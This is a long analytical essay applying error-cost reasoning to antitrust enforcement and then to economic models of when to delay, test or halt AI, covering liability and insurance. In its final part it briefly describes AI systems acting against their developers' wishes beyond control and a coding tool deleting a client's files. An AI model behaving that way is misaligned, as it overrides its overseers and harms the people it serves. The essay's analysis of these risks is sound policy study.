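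Baker had anticipated the example. By 1919 the Court had let manufacturers announce a retail price and stop supplying dealers who ignored it, as long as there was no agreement. Congress let states permit the practice in certain industries from 1952 to 1975, and later rulings made such cases harder to win. A firm with good lawyers could therefore often do most of what *Dr. Miles* forbade, so the precedent did less harm each year than its long life suggests.

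It is also unclear whether *Dr. Miles* was a mistake. After *Leegin*, some states kept their own strict bans. Alexander MacKay and David Smith compared nine of those states with 15 where the looser federal approach was most likely to apply, using purchases in over 1,000 categories of consumer goods. Where prices changed, they were usually higher in the 15 states, and sales were usually lower. If retailers had used the extra margin to provide services that customers wanted, sales should have gone up. MacKay and Smith did not systematically establish which manufacturers had set retail prices, and Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, questioned how much the study proves. Still, it weakens the best example of a wrongful intervention that lasted.

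Manne's more general argument, which does not depend on *Dr. Miles*, is that a clear and strict rule deters nearly everyone, so courts get few cases in which to reconsider it, and the worst rules may therefore survive longest. The useful conduct such a rule prevents leaves no evidence and has no advocates, much like the patients in Tabarrok's invisible graveyard. A harmful practice, by contrast, annoys customers and competitors, who can complain to another enforcer or sue. This is a good reason to expect wrongful interventions to go unnoticed. But complaints and lawsuits are part of antitrust enforcement, and they correct a wrongful inaction only if courts remain willing to hear them.

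### Counting both errors in merger control

Mergers offer a better test than precedents because there are many of them and economists can compare prices before and after. In *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015), the economist John Kwoka collected published studies of individual mergers and concluded that American enforcement had been too lenient. Michael Vita and David Osinski, of the FTC, reexamined the evidence. According to Manne, they found that prices had not risen after four of the seven mergers from the 2000s. The results of a fifth were in dispute, and the sixth was a completed merger that the authorities had successfully challenged. Only the seventh, Whirlpool's purchase of Maytag, its rival in household appliances, suggested lax enforcement.

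Selection also weakens a collection of published studies. In one draft, Stillerman, Bhattacharya and Illanes note that a merger enters the literature only if the firms proposed it, the authorities did not stop it, and a researcher chose to study it. Researchers may prefer mergers that made the news or have convenient data. Manne objects to the second condition because studies of completed mergers can reveal harmful mergers that went ahead but not good ones that the authorities blocked or discouraged.

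Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, tried to deal with both problems. They studied every deal worth more than $280 million from 2006 to 2017 between manufacturers of packaged consumer goods that sold competing products in the same area. There were 50 such deals, covering 130 product markets, such as canned soup. Using checkout data from tens of thousands of American shops, they compared prices for the same products in the same places before and after each merger, allowing for existing trends and seasonal changes. In some versions they also controlled for ingredient costs, or used areas where the merging firms sold very little as a comparison.

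Across these versions, the average effect on prices was between −0.6% and 1.0%, but in the main estimates of the 2024 revision, a quarter of the mergers raised prices by more than 5.3% and another quarter lowered them by more than 2.3%. In the quarter with the largest increases, the merging firms charged 10.0% more on average and their competitors 6.9% more. Bork had expected competitors to expand and undercut firms that raised prices. These competitors mostly raised theirs too, though the data cover only about two years, which is too short to rule out later entry.

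A small average does not show that the authorities are strict enough, because they stop the mergers they expect to be worst. Their strictness depends on how bad a merger has to look before they act. To estimate this, Bhattacharya and colleagues modeled an agency that combines an imperfect signal of how a merger will change prices with what it knows about mergers in general, and demands changes if the expected price increase is above some threshold. They estimated both the threshold and the accuracy of the agencies' forecasts from the agencies' decisions and the price changes that followed. The newest estimates put the threshold at an expected price increase of 4.8% to 6.3%.

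The model can also be used to estimate both errors under a different threshold. By the 2024 revision's estimates, a 5% threshold would have lowered the average price change by about one percentage point and let fewer harmful mergers through. It would have barely changed the chance of blocking a merger that would have cut prices, but the agencies would have had to challenge nearly three times as many deals.

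A stricter rule need not block many good mergers if the agency forecasts prices reasonably well. If an agency expects a merger to raise prices by 6% and its forecasts are typically off by three percentage points, the chance that the merger would lower prices is about 2%. If its forecasts are typically off by six points, the chance is 16%, and a stricter rule would block many more good mergers. So the result depends heavily on the model's estimate of how accurate the agencies are.

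The estimates have also changed between drafts. An early version of *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* put the average price increase at 1.5% and the threshold at 8% to 9%. The newest range for the threshold already includes 5%, so the 2024 figures for a move to 5% no longer describe a large change in policy. The version listed for publication in the *American Economic Review* in 2026 keeps the broader conclusion that greater strictness would lower prices and block few good mergers, at a much higher cost to the agencies. If so, the case against stricter merger control in these markets would rest mostly on decision costs, and Easterbrook's concern about false positives would matter little.

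That conclusion covers groceries and household goods, where products change slowly and price is a fair measure of harm. The model's false positives are blocked mergers that would have lowered prices, so they exclude mergers that would have produced a better product at a higher price. The model also cannot count deals that firms never proposed because they expected a challenge.

Assessments of the big brewing mergers depend on what is measured. The International Center for Law & Economics, which Manne founded, argues that critics of the mergers were wrong because average prices did not rise, the industry became less concentrated and craft beer thrived. It concedes that some beers became more expensive. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg found in 2017 that just after Miller and Coors combined their American businesses, prices jumped for their beers and for those of their main competitor, Anheuser-Busch.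 Both accounts can be true, because new brewers gave some drinkers more choice while people who kept buying the large brands paid more.

### Whether to keep the presumption

Scholars who accept error-cost analysis have drawn three different conclusions about Easterbrook's presumption. Lambert (2020), in *The Limits of Antitrust in the 21st Century*, would soften it by asking judges to decide whether the market power at stake is likely to be temporary or durable. A new firm may never grow big enough to compete where large firms have much lower costs, or where a product becomes more useful as more people join it, as with social networks. In such markets he would not automatically favour the defendant.

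This fits the evidence better than a single presumption for every case, but Lambert's sorting needs correction. He treats collusion as temporary because it is hard to maintain and invites entry, but the cartels Levenstein and Suslow studied lasted eight years on average, and most ended only when authorities intervened.

Lambert also revises Easterbrook's filters. He drops the test that asks whether the whole industry uses the same restraint, because one dominant firm can cut its competitors off from a vital supplier by itself. He would limit the output test to collusion, since a firm that drives out its competitors may sell more. He adds that courts should act only against conduct that both harms consumers and extends market power. Even then, they should act only if other laws or private arrangements are unlikely to deal with the problem better and the remedy does not require officials to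 know or control too much. This last condition applies Easterbrook's doubts about judges to the choice of remedy.

Hovenkamp goes further and traces the bias against enforcement to the economists George Stigler and Milton Friedman in the 1940s and 1950s. He argues that Easterbrook was defending it just as economists were abandoning it for models in which competition is usually imperfect. In his view, merger policy went wrong in the mid-1980s, and the error-cost framework survives mainly because it suits firms that profit from weak enforcement. That may explain why companies pay for such arguments, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. Baker and Lambert use the same framework to reach less permissive conclusions.

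In 2020, Hovenkamp and the economist Fiona Scott Morton also pointed to national trends, writing that firms' markups over cost had risen since the 1980s and that profits had gone from 2% to 14% of the economy in three decades. Manne disputes the figures and what they mean. When a national chain opens a shop in a new town, its national share rises and the town gains a competitor. One study he cites found that between 1990 and 2014 concentration rose nationally and fell locally. He seems right that national totals are weak evidence about any one market. The merger study is harder for him to dismiss because it compares the same products in the same places before and after a particular deal.

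Manne's case for restraint is strongest for new technology. He distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where only the possible outcomes are known, and from ignorance, where neither is. He thinks courts judging new business conduct are usually in a state of ignorance. But if nobody knows how often new conduct is harmful or how much harm it does, the threshold formula gives no answer. Manne relies instead on Easterbrook's claim about market self-correction, which two American rulings tested in digital markets in 2025.

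### Meta, Google and new competition

The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The agency had reviewed both deals at the time and let them through, so it was in effect asking a court to undo its own wrongful inaction. In November 2025 James Boasberg, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled for Meta. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta currently had monopoly power, whether or not it had such power earlier.

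The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, with Snapchat as Meta's main competitor. Boasberg found that TikTok and YouTube also belonged in it. By then, only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram, went to posts from friends. Most of the rest went to content from strangers, much of it short videos that AI systems select for each user, as on TikTok. People who lost access to one of these apps moved to the others. With TikTok counted, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

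The best recent example of self-correction is TikTok, a foreign entrant with a different product that took users from Meta, a firm many people had thought impossible to challenge. But TikTok became a serious competitor in the United States only around 2019, seven years after the Instagram deal, and the ruling does not settle whether users were worse off in between. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, so the government nearly removed the competitor whose presence won Meta the case. The FTC appealed the ruling in January 2026.

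In the Google case, the judge considered new competition only after finding a violation. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the same court, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices. Google's share of American searches had risen from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, so eleven years of high profits had not attracted a rival that could reduce its share. The Justice Department then asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

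Mehta refused in September 2025, in large part because of AI. Generative AI, he wrote, had "changed the course of this case". Chatbots such as ChatGPT had not yet replaced search engines, but people had begun to use them for questions they would once have typed into Google, and investors were giving AI companies more money than any search competitor had been able to raise. An Apple executive had testified that searches in Safari fell for the first time in April 2025. Mehta thought a court should be humble about predicting such a market, and he also let Google keep paying for default positions.

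But Mehta did not leave the correction to the market. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and for its AI assistant, Gemini, so that Google could not keep rival chatbots off phones as it had rival search engines. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, and in December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year. Like Easterbrook, Mehta treated new entry as a reason to avoid a drastic and possibly mistaken remedy, but he departed from Easterbrook in assuming that a dominant firm can block the entrants unless a court stops it.

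Defenders of the view that markets correct themselves can point out that the challenge to Google came from a technology few people expected when the government sued in 2020. Critics can point out that it came more than a decade after Google's dominance was plain. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal. The Justice Department and a group of states cross-appealed in February.

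## Economic models of when to hold back AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 an open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Economists knew how to value a delay in building a dam, but had done little work on whether slowing a technology useful in nearly every industry could be worthwhile. The antitrust evidence was also of little help, since most of it concerns overcharges that end when competition returns. Several economists have since modelled whether to slow AI, and much of their disagreement is about how people will find out whether it is harmful.

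### Waiting for the evidence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy of many sectors that all use an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If a disaster comes, the new technology does more harm than good from then on, and half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

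A sector should switch to AI when its extra output this year is worth more than the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. That loss is the probability that the disaster strikes now, times the probability that the sector cannot switch back, times the value of everything lost afterwards. The damage a sector could do ranges from one to five times its output, so the sectors with the lowest ratio should switch first.

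Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and they try two rates for the new one. Their formula gives the following path:

| Years | Chance a disaster is still coming | Sectors that should have switched, new technology improving 2.6% a year | Same, improving 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
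| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |

The faster-growing technology is the better one, yet after about 22 years society should be using less of it than of the slower one. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's power. With a discount rate of 4%, a trapped sector's losses add up to about 71 times the first year's loss if they grow by 2.6% a year, and to 500 times if they grow by 3.8%. The benefits grow in the same way, but society loses few of them by starting late, because a technology that will keep growing for centuries is worth almost as much if adoption begins ten years later.

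The result depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger just by waiting. In the table, the chance of a disaster falls by more than half during 20 years in which hardly anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity, and they suggest that people can recognise many misuses before a full rollout. That may be true of disinformation, but it is harder to believe of dangers that appear only when millions of people or other machines interact with the system.

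The disaster is also limited, since it harms the economy only through the sectors using the technology, and output continues afterwards. This fits a wave of AI-aided fraud better than human extinction, which would also reach the sectors that had not yet adopted it.

Private firms would adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm bears only the square root of the harm it does to society, so it bears 2 when the harm is 4. By their formula, the slower-growing technology would then reach every sector after about 31 years instead of 43. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, since a sector that does great damage to others may bear little of it, such as a social media platform that profits from AI-generated disinformation. A single tax on all sectors would slow adoption but leave this order unchanged, so they suggest also barring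 the most dangerous sectors from adopting until a set date.

### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people can discover harm from AI only by using it, and that the chance of discovery equals the share of possible uses they have adopted. Adopting AI for every possible use for one period would therefore reveal whether it is harmful.

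Suppose, using invented figures, that full use of AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and, if AI proves harmful, damage of 40. The second period counts for nine-tenths as much as the first. The entries show how much society should use AI in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn | If use reveals harm and can stop | If use reveals harm but cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
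| 10% | full | full | full |
| 20% | full | full | 69% |
| 27% | none | full | 45% |
| 35% | none | full | none |

At a 35% chance of harm, society expects to lose 4 in the first period, because 10 − 0.35 × 40 = −4. But it then knows the answer, and 65% of the time it goes on using a safe technology, which is worth 0.65 × 10 × 0.9 = 5.85. Trying AI is therefore worth 1.85 more than never using it. This holds up to a chance of harm of about 39%. (A sign error in Gans's January 2024 manuscript makes its printed limit higher.)

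If society cannot withdraw AI once it is in use, an optimist should hold some back and a moderate pessimist should try a little. If laboratories could discover the harm without public use, there would be no reason to adopt early in order to learn. Gans doubts that they can do this where AI changes how people behave. A laboratory could measure how chatbots affect an exam, for example, but it would miss how students and teachers later adapt.

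Both sides of this disagreement can be right about different harms. A laboratory can learn a good deal by asking a model how to make a pathogen, but it can learn much less about how chatbots will affect schools. So the case for early release is strongest for diffuse harms that build up slowly, and weakest for the harms that lead governments to consider a halt order.

The model is further limited by its assumptions that harm rises in proportion to use and that there is always a second period in which to apply what was learned. If the harm could end society, the planner would gain nothing from learning about it, and early adoption would lose its whole advantage.

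Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares policies for a case where two versions of a technology compete and either may be harmful. He finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance, because liability makes them take the uncertain harm into account without losing the benefits. He also finds a reason to put more scientists on the leading version even though it may be harmful, because if it improves enough, it will be worth using despite the harm.

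This works because he caps the harm at the value of two successful rounds of innovation. Firms would also need enough money to pay the damages, and a court would still have to exist to award them.

### Testing first, and why a tax falls short

A limited trial is an option between general release and waiting. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can release an AI product to everyone at once or to a group of testers. The test may reveal how much harm the product does to people who do not use it. A larger group makes this more likely but also causes more of the harm. In the second period, the developer either releases the product to everyone or withdraws it.

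Without regulation, the developer considers only the part of the outside harm that it bears itself. If it bears none and customers want the product, it skips the test. Economists would normally suggest a tax equal to the harm, so that the developer takes it into account. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles show that this tax fails when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator doesn't know how optimistic it is.

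Suppose releasing a product is worth 100 to its customers, and the regulator expects harm of 150 while the developer expects 50. If the regulator charges for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects a bill of 50 and goes ahead. Charging 150 in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, would stop a bad general release but would not produce the right test. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well, so it values the information more highly than the regulator does and tests on too many people. If the exponent in the model's formula for how testing produces information is one half, a moderate value, a developer that sees twice as much benefit for each unit of cost tests on four times as many people, unless a smaller test is already certain to give an answer.

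The tax could correct for this only if the regulator knew exactly what the developer believed. A developer that seemed more pessimistic would pay less, so it would have a reason to overstate its pessimism.

The proposed rule has two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited test. If it requires a test, it uses the results to decide whether to permit general release or order the product withdrawn. The rule needs only the regulator's own estimate of the harm.

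However, the economic model assumes that a withdrawn product does no harm in the second period. This is roughly true of a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers, but not of an AI model that people have already downloaded or dangerous instructions that a tester has already copied. The economic model also assumes that a test on 1% of users does about 1% of the harm of a full release, but one tester with the right skills could do nearly all of that harm.

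A more basic weakness for error-cost analysis is that the model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs and assumes the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. The regulator can therefore be unlucky but never systematically too fearful. This leaves out the mistake that worried Easterbrook most, in which officials condemn a useful practice because they do not understand it.

Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a firm would limit its own release to learn about risks to society. They cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that the AI developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an example of such a test. The project is good evidence that limited releases are practical for a frontier model, but weaker evidence about what a regulator could impose on an unwilling developer,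 because Anthropic chose the restriction itself.

### How good the tests must be

A test's usefulness depends on how well it separates safe models from harmful ones. Kaivanto expresses this in a single formula using signal detection theory, a branch of statistics concerned with telling signal from noise. Suppose a test gives every model a danger score. Safe models average 0, harmful models average more than 0, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

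The gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called discriminability, or d′. At d′ = 0 the test is no better than a coin toss. At d′ = 1, a random harmful model scores higher than a random safe one about 76% of the time, and at d′ = 4 about 99.8% of the time. The test in the first section's example, which flagged 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9.

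The regulator halts every model whose score is above some cutoff. To find the best cutoff, start with the likelihood ratio of harmful to safe at a score x. For these two bell curves it is

e^(d′x − d′²/2)

Halting costs less than permitting when this ratio is above

[P(safe) × C(FP)] / [P(harmful) × C(FN)]

Here C(FP) is the cost of a wrongful halt and C(FN) the cost of a wrongful permission, each counted as the extra cost over making the right decision. Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives the optimal cutoff:

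x* = (1/d′) [ln C(FP) − ln C(FN) + ln P(safe) − ln P(harmful) + d′²/2]

This is the simple decision threshold written as a test score, because a model that scores x* is harmful with probability p*.

Suppose 1% of models are harmful, a wrongful halt costs 1, and a wrongful permission costs 1,000. The log of the cost ratio is ln(1/1,000) = −6.91, and the log of the odds that a model is harmless is ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60. For d′ = 1, the cutoff is therefore −6.91 + 4.60 + 0.5 = −1.81. The last column gives the total cost of both errors over 10,000 models.

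| d′ | Cutoff x* | Safe models halted | Harmful models missed | Total error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.81 | 96.5% | 0.25% | 9,800 |
| 2 | −0.16 | 56% | 1.6% | 7,100 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% | 3,500 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 7.8% | 0.5% | 1,300 |

Halting all 10,000 models would cost as much as 9,900 wrongful halts. Using the weakest test saves only about 1% of that, because the regulator would still halt nearly every model. If a wrongful halt costs $1 billion, raising d′ from 1 to 4 is worth about $850 million for every model tested, which would pay for a lot of research into better tests.

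A weak test can lead to permissiveness as well as caution. If a wrongful permission cost only 10 times as much as a wrongful halt, the best cutoff at d′ = 1 would be 2.79, and the regulator would permit 99% of the safe models and 96% of the harmful ones. The weaker the test, the more the decision depends on the assumed costs rather than the test result.

Kaivanto uses this to divide decisions into three zones. The regulator should stop the technology now, without waiting for better science, if the best policy is to halt practically every model whatever it scores. It should permit the technology now if the best policy is to pass practically every model. Otherwise, it should wait and monitor. He illustrates "practically every" with a distance of 0.004 from halting or passing them all. By that standard, the first row of the table falls in the wait-and-monitor zone, though it halts 96.5% of safe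 models.

The borders of the zones depend heavily on the quality of the test. If 1% of models are harmful and d′ = 1, the stop zone begins when a wrongful permission does about 2,300 times as much harm as a wrongful halt. If d′ = 4, it begins at about 12 billion times as much. A government with good tests would therefore need an extraordinarily high estimate of the harm to justify ignoring their results.

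The formula may also explain why arguments over AI become polarised. People who distrust the experts treat d′ as zero, so even a small difference between the two expected costs puts them in the stop zone or the permit zone. Two groups with slightly different views of the costs can therefore demand opposite policies, and new test results won't change either group's position.

Kaivanto insists that a regulator choose a specific intervention before estimating the costs. A mistaken week-long pause and a mistaken permanent ban have different costs, so one may pass where the other fails. He counts any new danger the intervention creates against it, and lost option value against permission. Finally, he would compare the interventions that pass by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, including the direct cost of carrying them out.

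### Where a test environment reaches its limit

Kaivanto uses this reasoning to argue for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try a new product on a limited scale for a limited time while a regulator watches. The small scale limits the harm a mistake can do and keeps the decision in the wait-and-monitor zone, and the trial improves d′ and the cost estimates. Financial regulators have used sandboxes for about a decade, and one database he cites listed 142 in operation in 2024.

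Kaivanto thinks sandboxes do not suit general-purpose models. A regulator can list what might go wrong with software that reads chest X-rays. But a general model may help careless users, careful users and criminals with tasks nobody has thought of, and people can combine it with other tools. The regulator cannot put figures on the costs of false positives and false negatives, C(FP) and C(FN), for an open-ended list of uses, so it cannot apply the formula. Kaivanto concludes that a sandbox for such models would need a different theory.

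That appears to conflict with the two-stage rule of Guerreiro and colleagues, who recommend testing for AI in general. The conflict is smaller if the test is narrow. If a developer gives a model to a few dozen chosen firms for one purpose, the uses are few enough for a regulator to examine. But the trial cannot show how the public would use the same model after a general release. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that short-run harms are a fair, if noisy, guide to long-run harms, which is easier to accept for fraud than for a capability that few testers would think to try.

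Even for narrow products, interest groups will contest the costs and the shape of the score curves, as Kaivanto accepts. He adds that research by people with a stake in the outcome can lower d′. To measure d′ directly, researchers would also need a set of models already known to be harmful, and they hope never to have such a set for catastrophic harm.

### Growth against extinction

The models above measure harm in lost output. In *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones examined whether to use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a small chance of killing everyone. As Acemoglu and Lensman summarise it, the answer depends crucially on risk aversion and on whether the satisfaction people get from consumption has an upper limit.

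An example of a single choice, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's standard of living is worth six years' consumption, and AI will either make everyone much richer or kill everyone. The table gives the largest chance of extinction a person would accept, with risk aversion defined as in Weitzman's formula.

| Risk aversion | Ten times richer | 1,000 times richer | Ten times richer and twice as long to live |
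|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 54% | 64% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% | 57% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 54% |

At a risk aversion of 1, more wealth always justifies more risk. Above 1, the satisfaction wealth can bring is limited, and at 2 no amount of wealth would justify a risk above about 14%. People who already have plenty gain little from more wealth, and they can enjoy it only if they survive.

These figures are again the decision threshold, calculated with satisfaction instead of dollars. At a risk aversion of 2, becoming ten times richer adds 0.9 to a life worth 6, so the threshold is 0.9 / (0.9 + 6), or 13%. A false positive here is a halt that denies people the extra growth, and how much satisfaction they lose depends on how rich they already are.

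Longer life changes the answer because it adds years of life, which are also what extinction takes away. In the last column, risk aversion hardly matters. Someone whose remaining years would double, with no extra money, would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. How much risk looks reasonable therefore depends heavily on whether AI will mainly produce more goods or cure ageing, and both are guesses about technology that does not exist.

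The calculation is also a weak guide to halting AI because it treats the choice as now or never. If the same benefits would still be available after ten years of safety research, even someone who would accept a 13% chance of extinction rather than give up AI for good should prefer to wait. The loss from a wrongful halt is then the loss from the delay.

In a related model by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), extinction risk can first rise with consumption, then fall once society has moved enough researchers into reducing it. Such a society might rationally accept a period of danger to reach safety, but it would have to survive that period to get there.

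### Delay counted in lives

Even if AI eventually delivers everything its supporters hope for, people will die while it is delayed. Bostrom (2026) builds his case on this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure much of what kills them. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building such a system would kill everyone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

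His models allow for progress in safety research, the quality of the extra years and people's preference for earlier benefits. They suggest that it is often worth accepting even a high probability of catastrophe. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people makes the best launch date even earlier.

For many of the cases he modelled, he advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

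A simple calculation shows the structure of the argument. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of those alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all those deaths but has a 20% chance of killing everyone if launched now. Each year of delay then costs 0.75% of the living and gives researchers time to reduce the risk. The best delay depends on how quickly they do it:

- If a year's work cuts the remaining risk by 2%, the first year of delay reduces it by only 0.4 percentage points, so the best time to launch is now.
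- If a year's work cuts it by 10%, the best delay is about ten years.
- If a year's work halves it, the best delay is four years, after which the remaining risk is about 1%.

The same count of deaths can support either a quick launch or a pause. It favours speed most when safety research is hopeless. That conclusion is uncomfortable, because a society in that position might prefer not to launch at all. The calculation excludes that choice because everyone alive today would eventually die without the technology.

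The result also depends on AI being the only way to defeat ageing. Bostrom accepts that if medicine could extend life by other means, the best launch date could be considerably later. In the calculation above, halving the yearly death rate through ordinary medicine would lengthen the best delay in the second case from ten years to about sixteen.

Bostrom's choice of a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, matters even more. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising extinction risk, but set it aside to keep the paper from getting longer. He adds that anyone choosing a launch date all things considered would need to weigh factors he left out.

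If only living people count, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million deaths, or about 16 months of delay. If 100 billion future people count equally, it is equivalent to more than a billion deaths, or about 18 years of delay. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects even though the paper counts his own interests. He is 58 and thinks about his chances of reaching 65 before an AI catastrophe kills him.

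A long halt may not be the best choice even when future people are counted. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from other existential threats, such as engineered diseases, so delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to increase it if the risk from AI is low. He also warns of a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up during a delay and makes progress more abrupt when work resumes.

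Suppose threats other than AI together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove them. Someone trying only to minimise extinction risk should keep delaying while each year of safety work reduces the AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Someone counting only deaths among people alive today would need a reduction of about 0.75 points to justify a year's delay. Under either standard, a government would need to know how much a year of delay reduces the AI risk.

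## Whether anything would correct a failure to stop dangerous AI, 2022 to 2026

The economists who modelled delay relied on a planner to decide correctly, while Easterbrook relied on self-correction. Self-correction depends on the six conditions drawn from his account of monopoly, which AI can meet for one kind of harm but not for another.

Ordinary AI harms come from faulty products, such as a chatbot that gives wrong tax advice or a coding tool that deletes a client's files. Catastrophic harms could come from misuse, in which someone uses a model to help build a mass-casualty weapon, or from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it.

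### Losses that arrive all at once

Self-correction works best when losses are limited and build up over time, as they usually do with faulty products. If a tax chatbot costs its customers $1 million a month, withdrawing it a month earlier saves $1 million. But if a model helps someone make a pathogen that spreads from a single release, withdrawing the model after doctors identify the pathogen would save few of the victims.

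Several writers doubt that the loss could be as large as some AI researchers fear. The L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that Michael Vermeer, a security specialist at the research organisation RAND, considers forecasts of extinction closer to prophecies because each depends on assumptions nobody can test. He and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible routes to extinction. They did not rule out extinction, but judged that each route would need human action and that anyone attempting it would face serious obstacles. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* expects crises that could kill people without ending civilisation.

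These are good reasons to lower the estimated probability of extinction, but the case for intervention does not depend on extinction. At $10 million per death, the figure used for the 737 MAX, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion. If a wrongful halt cost $100 billion, the threshold for intervening would be a probability of about 1%. The need for human action also offers little reassurance about misuse, which by definition involves people acting.

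### Why profit attracts the wrong newcomers

A monopolist's high price attracts competitors that bring the price down, and something similar happens with faulty AI products. The customers bear the loss themselves, so they switch to a more reliable competitor, which earns the profit.

Most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers of the firm that caused it. Buyers may be happy with a model that is also good at finding weaknesses in a hospital's network. Other developers then see from its profits that such models sell, and they build more of them.

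Suppose identical firms each choose how much to sell, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Suppose also that every firm's model has its own 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year.

| Firms in the market | Loss from monopoly pricing, as a share of the possible gains from trade | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 11% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 4.9% |
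| 10 | 0.8% | 9.6% |

The entry of new competitors nearly eliminates the harm that antitrust law is meant to prevent and makes an AI catastrophe almost ten times as likely. The 1% figure is invented, but entry raises the risk of catastrophe whenever each new model adds some danger of its own.

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, gives the best reason to think that spreading AI could reduce the danger. He argues that the abilities that create the risk are also the tools for managing it, so safety depends on spreading defensive AI widely. But this could take many firms. If each firm's model carried a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and each additional firm's tools cut the danger from every model by 20%, the total yearly chance would rise from 1% with one firm to about 2% with four or five, and would fall below 1% again only with 13. So his argument could be right in the long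 run and still leave a dangerous period. It is also stronger for hacking, where a defender can use AI to find and repair a flaw before an attacker finds it, than for a pathogen, since people must make, test and distribute a vaccine.

### Damages and insurance

The law can give developers an incentive that the market doesn't by making them pay for the harm. The International Center for Law & Economics opposed a licensing system in its *ICLE Response to the AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, a submission to the US government, but suggested looking at strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm even if it was careful. Strict liability would work well for the tax chatbot, whose maker can probably afford the refunds.

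Liability works badly when the harm exceeds everything the firm owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion could spend $50 million a year on safeguards that would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguards would save society an expected $500 million a year. But the developer can lose only the $1 billion it has, so they would save it an expected $5 million, and it would not buy them. They would be worth buying only if the developer were worth at least $10 billion. Larger developers have more to lose, but none could pay damages for a million deaths.

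Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, add practical objections to relying on damages alone. Courts have too little time and money, victims will often struggle to trace a harm to a particular wrongdoer, and penalties may be too small to deter.

Insurance could help with the firms that cannot pay. An insurer that has to cover the damage will ask about safeguards and charge more where they are poor, so it acts somewhat like a private regulator. This works best when claims are frequent and unrelated. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see fewer than 80 or more than 120. If all 10,000 use the same AI model, a single flaw could cause every loss at once, for a total of $10 billion. Insurers also have no past claims from AI catastrophes on which to base premiums.

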